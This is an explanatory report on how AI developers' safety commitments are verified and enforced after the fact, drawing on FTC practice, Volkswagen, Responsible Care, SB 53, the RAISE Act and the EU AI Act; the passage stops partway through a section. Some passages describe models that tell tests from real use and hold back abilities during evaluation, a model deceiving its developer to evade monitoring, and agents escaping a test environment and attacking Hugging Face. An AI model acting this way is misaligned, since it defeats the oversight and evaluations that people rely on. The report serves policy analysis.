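# Verifying compliance with safety commitments that are enforced after the fact

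## Promises, breaches and enforcement after the fact

A commitment is a statement in which an actor promises to do, or not to do, something specific. Companies often make them: an airline may make commitments about refunds, a chemical plant about what it discharges into a river, and a website about how it uses customers' addresses. Many of these have no legal force. A commitment is binding when a public authority or a court can enforce it under a statute, an order, a contract or a law against deception.

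Many binding commitments are enforced only after the fact. A company makes a promise and carries on with its business without any prior check, and a regulator contacts it only if someone suspects a breach. Much of privacy, workplace and environmental law works this way, and since January 2026 so do the safety promises of the largest AI developers in California. Anyone checking whether a company kept its promise must reconstruct its past conduct, usually from records the company itself holds. Even complete records may not settle the matter, because a company can do everything the wording requires (formal compliance) without achieving the commitment's purpose (substantive compliance).

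### An invented commitment

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's statute, a company qualifies once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties begin at annual revenues above $500 million. A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if the tests find something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. Frameworks often rely on a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises to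 treat the model differently. A model can reach the threshold without having harmed anyone.

Real frameworks are long and hedged, so a short made-up commitment is easier to reason about. Suppose a developer publishes this on its website:

> We will test every new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. We will withhold any model that crosses our threshold for that ability until our filter against such requests works.

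The developer has two duties, to run the test and not to release a model that crosses the threshold, and a breach of each would leave different evidence. A skipped test leaves a gap in the developer's internal files. If the developer releases a model that crossed the threshold, anyone can use the model, but only people inside the company may know what the test found.

A developer could also run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. They also note that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The invented wording does not specify whether a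 model has "crossed" a threshold when the tests fail to show that it stayed below.

### Four ways a promise becomes binding

The invented commitment is currently just two sentences on a website. A legislature could pass a law making it binding. California took this approach with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so each company is legally bound by what it wrote.

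An order can do the same for a single company. In the United States, many such orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition. According to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), it may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. The company can contest the complaint or sign a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order and gives up judicial review without admitting liability. If the commissioners accept the agreement, they normally invite public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once this consent order (a settlement that an agency or court has turned into an order) is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty. An order can also include arrangements for checking compliance, which a bare promise lacks. Workplace Privacy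 Report's *FTC settles privacy and security allegations with online merchant* (2022) describes an order requiring a merchant to obtain outside assessments of its information security programme, covering the first 180 days and then each two-year period for 20 years.

The testing promise can also be enforced through a contract with a public authority. A defence ministry that buys access to a model could write the promise into the purchase agreement, and could then seek a customer's usual remedies if the developer broke it. Such contracts can also limit enforcement by statute, because SB 53, under its own terms, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

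The remaining route needs no new legal instrument, because laws against deception can apply to what a company has already told the public. Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. The statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices that have counted as deceptive. The FTC presumes that express claims, and claims that significantly involve health or safety, are material, and it generally leaves obvious puffery alone.

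A slogan such as "safety is in our DNA" would therefore probably escape liability for deception, whereas "we will test every new model" describes a practice that either happens or does not. Deception law is still an imperfect fit because it protects people in their decisions as consumers, and a developer could argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of a biological weapons test. The presumptions about express claims and safety claims would help the agency counter that argument but would not eliminate it.

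Regulators have used this route for years. The FTC obtained settlement orders against Facebook and Google over charges that the companies had violated their privacy promises, and the orders turned loose public promises into strict requirements. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His complaint describes the company's promises about safety and security as deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

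### Checking before and checking after

Speed limits are a familiar case of after-the-fact enforcement. Drivers don't need police permission before a journey, but cameras and patrols catch some of those who speed, and they are fined. Medicines need prior approval, which means a manufacturer submits its trial results to a regulator and may not sell the drug until the regulator agrees. If the authority does nothing, the drug stays off the market, but the driver can speed without penalty.

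Some arrangements fall in between, and the FTC runs two of them. Parties to large mergers must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, then wait a specified number of days before completing the deal. If either agency wants to investigate further, it sends a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait, and completing the merger without complying with that request is illegal. The agencies check the merger in advance but don't strictly approve it, because the parties may complete it once the waiting period ends. Drug makers must file certain agreements they make with one another within ten business days of signing. The FTC has no timetable for reviewing these agreements and neither approves nor rejects them.

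California's AI statute is more like that filing duty than like drug licensing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as relying on disclosure rather than on pre-approval or on after-the-fact liability alone.

Under the invented commitment, the developer's own staff run the test, decide whether the model crossed the threshold, and judge whether the filter works. The commitment can easily be mistaken for prior approval because it sets conditions for release, but outsiders become involved only later, if at all.

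Enforcement after the fact can also come before any harm. The developer breaks its promise on the day it releases an untested model, whether or not anyone ever misuses it, and an authority that learned of the release that day could act at once. The FTC can even ask a court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is about to violate" a law the agency enforces. In practice, seeking such an injunction requires someone to foresee the violation, which is rare when companies make the relevant decisions internally.

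### Finding out and acting on it

Verification means finding out what an actor did, and enforcement means acting on the findings. The distinction often comes up in arms control, where governments have long negotiated over inspections without being sure how they would respond to cheating. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ikle (1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection alone will not deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain from cheating. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* the next year that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

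A fine of any size also does little if nobody can discover the conduct that would trigger it. An agency may have wide powers to punish but no routine way to detect violations, or it may collect reports that it has no authority to act on. The FTC can do both for companies already under an order, since it monitors all its orders for compliance and can go to court for penalties. The deception rules alone do not provide for such routine monitoring of a company that has merely published a promise.

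Verification is useful even when all parties keep their commitments. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that good verification raises the parties' confidence that giving up a weapon will improve their security. Competing AI developers may be in a similar position, since a company that holds back a profitable model would like to know that its rivals are holding back theirs.

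### From promise to remedy

Enforcing a promise after the fact involves a series of steps: the promise itself, the conduct, detection, investigation, proof and the remedy. The real case of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of other online businesses and let them display its seal, shows how the steps connect. TRUSTe stated on its website that it recertified companies with the seal every year. According to the FTC's *Privacy and Security Data Update 2015*, the agency alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances from 2006 until January 2013. The alleged breach closely resembles the invented one, in which a company promises to run a check every time and then does not.

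A promise has to be specific enough that a developer's conduct can contradict it. "Every year" meets this test, and so does "every new model", although it may be unclear whether an updated version of an old model counts as new. "Works" is much weaker. A filter that stops nine requests in ten could be said to work or to fail, and a developer that never wrote down a required figure can choose one later.

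A company can breach a safety commitment for ordinary reasons. A team under deadline may skip a test or run a reduced version of it, or a manager may release the model while its filter is still being repaired. Some breaches are deliberate. In others, the people who wrote the commitment don't know that colleagues are breaking it, which matters when someone later has to tell an investigator what the company knew.

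**Detection** requires that someone able to act on the breach learn of it, and the chance of this is the detection probability. The way a promise is set up can make that probability low. Outsiders could not tell a website that had missed its yearly check from one that had passed, because both carried the seal. The alleged lapses at TRUSTe went on for at least six years. Users of an AI model have the same problem, since they see the model but never the test. The breach may go undetected unless an employee talks, an inspector looks or something goes visibly wrong.

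During an **investigation**, an agency gathers evidence of a suspected breach. The FTC can demand documents, testimony and, through a civil investigative demand, written answers to questions. The recipient may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, and if it still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. The recipient faces penalties for contempt only if it disobeys that order. This process can take months, during which staff may leave and files may disappear. An agency may also lack people who can tell from an AI evaluation log whether a test was serious or token. FTC investigations are generally confidential until there is a complaint, so an outsider who sees no action cannot tell whether the agency is looking into the matter or is unaware of it.

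The FTC needs only "reason to believe" to open a case, but it needs much stronger **proof** to win one. A company that contests an administrative complaint gets a trial-type hearing before an administrative law judge. The case can then go to the full Commission, a federal court of appeals and possibly the Supreme Court. In the invented case, a breach of the testing duty would be fairly easy to prove with access to the files, which would show whether there was a record of a test for this model. To show that the filter did not "work", experts would have to argue over what the word meant. Settlement avoids all this, but a company that signs a consent agreement admits nothing, so the public gets an order without a finding that anyone broke a promise. The agency finalised an order against TRUSTe, for example, but the figure of 1,000 missed checks is still an allegation.

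**The remedy** can fail even after everything else has gone well. The FTC has to persuade a federal court to assess a civil penalty, because it cannot collect one on its own authority. The penalty may be small compared with what the company earned from the breach, or the harm may exceed what the company can pay. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, identified this inability to pay, along with the chance that nobody sues, as what dilutes the incentives that liability creates. Courts also cannot reverse some harms. A judge can order a developer to withdraw a model from its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded or undo an attack.

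Detection, investigation, proof and remedy each depend on the step before, so modest weaknesses compound quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a breach has already happened and that each step has a 70 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The breach would then be remedied about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Making any one step certain would raise that only to about 34 percent. Nobody has measured these figures for AI commitments, and the real ones may be far better or worse. Still, the arithmetic suggests why a regime that is strong at one step, such as one with very high fines, can leave most breaches without consequence.

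When a remedy does come, it is often an order about what the company must do in future. The order is a new commitment with a heavier sanction behind it, and the company can break it in all the same ways as the first. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the company complies, and the merchant's order provides for this with two decades of outside assessments.

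## Formal compliance and actual conduct

An investigator can judge formal compliance by comparing an actor's conduct with the wording of its commitment and any procedure that wording prescribes. To judge substantive compliance, the investigator must also state the commitment's purpose, which is easy to state too broadly. The invented commitment is meant to ensure that nobody can get a model from this developer that helps a novice make a biological weapon. It cannot ensure that no biological attack happens, because that also depends on rival developers, laboratories and their suppliers, and whether anyone wants to attack.

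Compliance of either kind therefore doesn't determine whether harm occurs. A developer might keep both the letter and the purpose of its promise, and an attacker might still cause harm with a competitor's model. Another developer might break its promise by releasing an untested model but hurt no one, because the model turns out to be no help with biology. An authority that looked only for harm would investigate the wrong company and miss the second developer's breach.

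A developer can also breach the wording of a commitment while serving its purpose. For example, it might skip a required test and withhold the model because a rival has just found that a nearly identical system is dangerous. Regulators worry far more about the opposite case, where a developer can claim to have followed the wording but has not served the purpose. Scholars of law and of organisations have described several ways this happens, and the differences matter here because an investigator has to prove something different in each.

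### Hiding a breach and arguing it away

Concealment is the simplest way for an actor to appear to comply when it hasn't. The actor breaks its commitment and hides the fact, for instance by logging a result for a test that nobody ran. It only appears to comply formally, so once the facts come out, it can't defend itself by citing the commitment's wording.

Creative compliance can continue even after it is disclosed. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes it as keeping to the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. In one of her examples, financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll charge on British employers and employees, by paying part of their salaries as bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was not traded on one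 but which staff could sell at once.

Another of her examples shows how much a precise definition can help people avoid it. In the 1980s a British company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its own accounts. The law counted company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. A could therefore take exactly half the shares, leave the other half with its bank, and let each side appoint half the directors. If A's directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's, A would control B's decisions while keeping B's debts out of its own accounts.

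McBarnet stresses that an agency must win the argument that conduct was non-compliant before it can impose sanctions, and many schemes survive because nobody contests them. Even a company that loses in court usually escapes the stigma of fraud, because it has still applied the law, however badly. When a court ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment, Apple responded by charging commission on the resulting sales, which invited an argument of this kind over compliance. A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, as TRUSTe's yearly checks suggest, but it also lets a company's lawyers work out exactly what the company can do without breaking it.

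### Policies for show

Companies often respond to a legal demand by setting up an office, a code of conduct or a training course. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but gave employers little detail about what they had to do. Many created what she called symbolic structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of attention to the law whether or not hiring and promotion changed.

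American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that such programmes may do little to reduce misconduct while still reducing liability. A company can benefit from this cosmetic compliance even if it doesn't reduce misconduct, because courts and agencies can see the programme much more easily than its effects.

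Both arguments draw on an older idea, which Meyer and Rowan (1977) called decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, but keep these structures separate from their daily work to protect it. This can happen without anyone lying. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, conducted 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons. Some managers did it deliberately, while elsewhere the gap emerged from uncoordinated local decisions. Finding such a gap therefore does not show that anyone intended it.

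In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company has a policy that people don't carry out. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) call this the "classic" notion in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy faithfully but it doesn't serve its purpose, as when every employee attends a safety course that prevents no accidents.

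Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling, because outsiders now press organisations to do what their policies say. They also expect that where nobody can tell whether an activity works, organisations will add staff and procedures to monitor it, reform it repeatedly, and divert resources from their main goals. An auditor who checks only whether people follow the policy will approve all of this.

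### Volkswagen's defeat device

American regulators certified new cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers through a published driving cycle. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015.

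Volkswagen's cars passed the prescribed test, but the company broke other rules. American law also banned defeat devices, which weaken emission controls in normal driving, and required manufacturers to tell regulators about software that altered those controls. Volkswagen breached both duties and hid the software, so its conduct was concealment rather than formal compliance or an extreme form of creative compliance. The company could not defend its conduct under any reading of the rules, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

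Carmakers' conduct in Europe came closer to creative compliance. European law banned defeat devices too, but made an exception for those needed to protect the engine. Several carmakers, including Volkswagen, relied on that exception to reduce emission controls in cool weather. They had a textual argument for doing so until the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the exception narrowly.

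The researchers whose work exposed the fraud in the United States weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. They fitted portable instruments to three cars, including two Volkswagens. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of roughly 15 to 35, and the other by a factor of roughly 5 to 20. The engineers published the figures in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's Air Resources Board tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated.

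Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software. The engineers succeeded because they measured the cars' emissions on the road, under conditions the company hadn't prepared for. Even so, Volkswagen didn't admit to the software until sixteen months after they published. Regulators obtained the admission by withholding approval that Volkswagen needed before it could sell its next cars, which an agency that acts only after the fact can't do.

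### Responsible Care

One scandal is weak evidence of how often companies across an industry break their promises. King and Lenox (2000) studied this question in the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and a decade in which the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

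The codes listed what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met it with a programme to use less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, but the programme required no outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. No court or public authority enforced the codes either, so the study is about commitments with weaker enforcement than binding ones.

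The researchers compared members with non-members, using the emissions that plants reported to the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each sector and year, scored each plant by its distance from that estimate, and combined the plant scores into a score for each firm.

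Firms whose plants were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the firm-level score. This gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms, a method that in practice relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore describe the evidence that membership slowed improvement as weak, but are more confident that it did not speed improvement up.

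Non-members' yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, other things equal, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards companies that had not joined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden this difference. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the trade association could have credited its programme.

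The study's results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The models also accounted for less than 7 percent of the variation in relative improvement, partly because a plant's emissions tend to drop suddenly when it installs new equipment and then stay flat for years. The study measured membership and emissions but not daily practice inside the plants, so it can't distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which companies ignore the codes, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow the codes to no effect.

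### When commitments become real

A commitment made for appearances may later change what a company does. For example, an equal opportunity officer hired for appearances may take the job seriously and start objecting to decisions. King and Lenox describe how a programme like Responsible Care could work without formal penalties: chief executives can embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting, managers can come to share new norms, and plants can learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could have happened, but on average members' emissions showed no effect.

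Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study which ones kept a commitment to police themselves. The facilities had made this commitment under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. They were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

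The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox's suspicion, based on their study of Responsible Care, that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They may both be right, because a company that signs up to escape an immediate threat has what it wanted once it signs, whereas one that expects regular inspections has a reason to change its conduct. Neither study settles the question. Inspectors choose which facilities to watch, so closely watched ones may differ in other ways, and King and Lenox had no programme with sanctions in their data. They instead compared Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which had a federal regulator behind it and a strong reputation for reducing accident risk. But that body also had fewer companies to manage and less competition among them.

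Customers can also pressure firms to comply. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held ISO certificates, which attest that a company's management meets an international standard. The firms chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected those customers to impose, so the certificate alone was a poor guide to what a firm did.

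Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The reforms fit that description, but a company can have a verified management system without reducing its emissions.

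### The invented commitment again

The developer's conduct could diverge from its promises about testing and release in at least five ways.

| What the developer does | Kind of divergence | Does it keep to the wording? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test and logs a passing result | Concealment | No | An employee, or computing records that show no test |
| Calls a new model an "update" and doesn't test it | Creative compliance | Arguably | A comparison of the model with its predecessor |
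| Appoints a safety committee that has no power to delay a release | Cosmetic compliance | The wording doesn't mention a committee | Minutes of objections, set beside release dates |
| Publishes the promise but gives staff no time to run the test | Policy–practice decoupling | No | Missing test records |
| Runs every test, using questions that don't predict what a novice could do | Means–ends decoupling | Yes | Independent trials with real novices on harmless stand-in tasks |

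An enforcer could show a clear breach in the first and fourth cases if it could get the records. In the second, it would have to win a dispute over the meaning of "new", and the developer might avoid that dispute by rewriting its framework before the release, as some AI companies have done. The committee is not a breach in itself, but it could lead an investigator to stop looking.

The last case is realistic, and it is the hardest because the developer has done exactly what it said it would do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore hold back its abilities during a test and show them to users later, much like Volkswagen's defeat device but without an engineer having written it to do so. The developer would be as mistaken about the model as everyone else. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, just as repeating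 the laboratory emissions test would not have revealed the defeat device.

A statute that holds a developer to the wording of its own commitments would help little here. The law against deception might help more, because it considers what a reasonable person would understand a statement to mean. Someone who reads that a company tests for a dangerous ability will probably assume that the test can detect it.

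## Which AI safety commitments are binding, and on whom

The invented developer's promise to test every new model could fall under several laws, and the consequences of breaking it would depend on which one an enforcer used. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties regardless of what a developer has promised. OpenAI has further obligations under agreements it reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Laws against deception cover almost any company that describes its practices to the public. The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force.

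| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duties | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Frontier developers, though the framework duty and the penalties apply only to large ones | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
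| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same companies, if their models have a link to New York | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The state attorney general, and a new state office for the filing duty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
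| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI | Keep a safety committee that can halt releases, give notice of certain changes, attend regular meetings | The state attorney general, in San Francisco Superior Court | No penalty stated |
| FTC Act | Most companies doing business in the United States | Don't deceive consumers | The FTC | Usually an order first, then civil penalties for breaking it |
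| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Businesses operating in California | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation in a public case, plus injunctions and restitution |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody, as a matter of law | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Nobody | Nothing |

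### California's SB 53

The central duty in SB 53 falls on large frontier developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies after assessing a model against those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's internal use of its models.

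The statute sets no threshold and prescribes no test. If the invented developer put its two sentences into its framework, it would have a legal duty to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. A competitor whose framework promised such tests "where appropriate" would have a much looser duty.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The invented promise fits this definition, but an enforcer would generally need another law to enforce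 a promise about how a chatbot talks to teenagers.

Frontier developers, large or small, also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would not cover an invented test result, but it might cover a sincere report of a poor test, so the ban is of little use against means–ends decoupling.

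A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers do not have to publish a report for a model that only their own staff use, or one that they share mainly for development or evaluation. For internal use, a large developer instead sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

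Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however, and covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
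- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

An AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers may meet none of these conditions. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, only the fourth could apply, and the developer could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, apparently saw a gap here after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to convene experts to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight,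 Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), one proposal would add "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition. The legislature would have to adopt the change, because an executive order cannot rewrite the statute.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers also have a legal duty to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so. The statute also doesn't explain how to count violations. If the invented developer released an untested model and left it online for a year,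 the attorney general might argue for one violation per day or per user, while the company would argue for one in total.

The legislature has not raised SB 53's penalties, but it has since passed related laws. Counsel Stack's copy of the penalty clause, *California § 22757.15* (2025), lists only the original 2025 enactment in its history. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

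### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The act does not bind developers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

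Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 word for word, including the duty to comply with one's own framework, the ban on misleading statements and the narrow definition of an incident. The differences mostly favour the enforcer. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A developer also needs New York's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

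New York also gives developers much less time to report an incident, 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, and a company could argue that this happened only when its internal investigation finished. That argument would fail in New York if staff had already learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, because the 72 hours start then or when the developer determines that one has occurred.

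A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and large developers will pay its costs. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and renewing it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its significant owners and people the state can contact. This requirement is a little like prior approval, but the office does not evaluate whether the model is safe.

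After notice and a hearing, the office can itself impose the $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. To penalize the more serious breaches, including a developer's failure to follow its framework, the attorney general has to go to court. The act creates no right for private parties to sue.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models against theft and tampering. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25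 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

These duties apply even to a developer that has published nothing, but they are broad, and "assess and mitigate" does not specify which tests a company must run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework and to report to the Commission on each covered model. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

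A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act, while a company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Breaking a promise in the code therefore does not automatically breach the act. A signatory that skipped a test could argue that it met the legal duty another way, but it would have lost its easiest defence.

Only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for an intentional or negligent infringement is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum under SB 53, by contrast, does not rise with the size of the company. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum for one violation would be about 0.005 percent of revenue. These maximums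 are a poor guide to what enforcers will actually impose.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision, much as the FTC turns a settlement into an order. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, the act gives providers until August 2027 to comply, so whether a company is in breach might depend on when it first released the model.

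### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls its business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so he could object when OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized".

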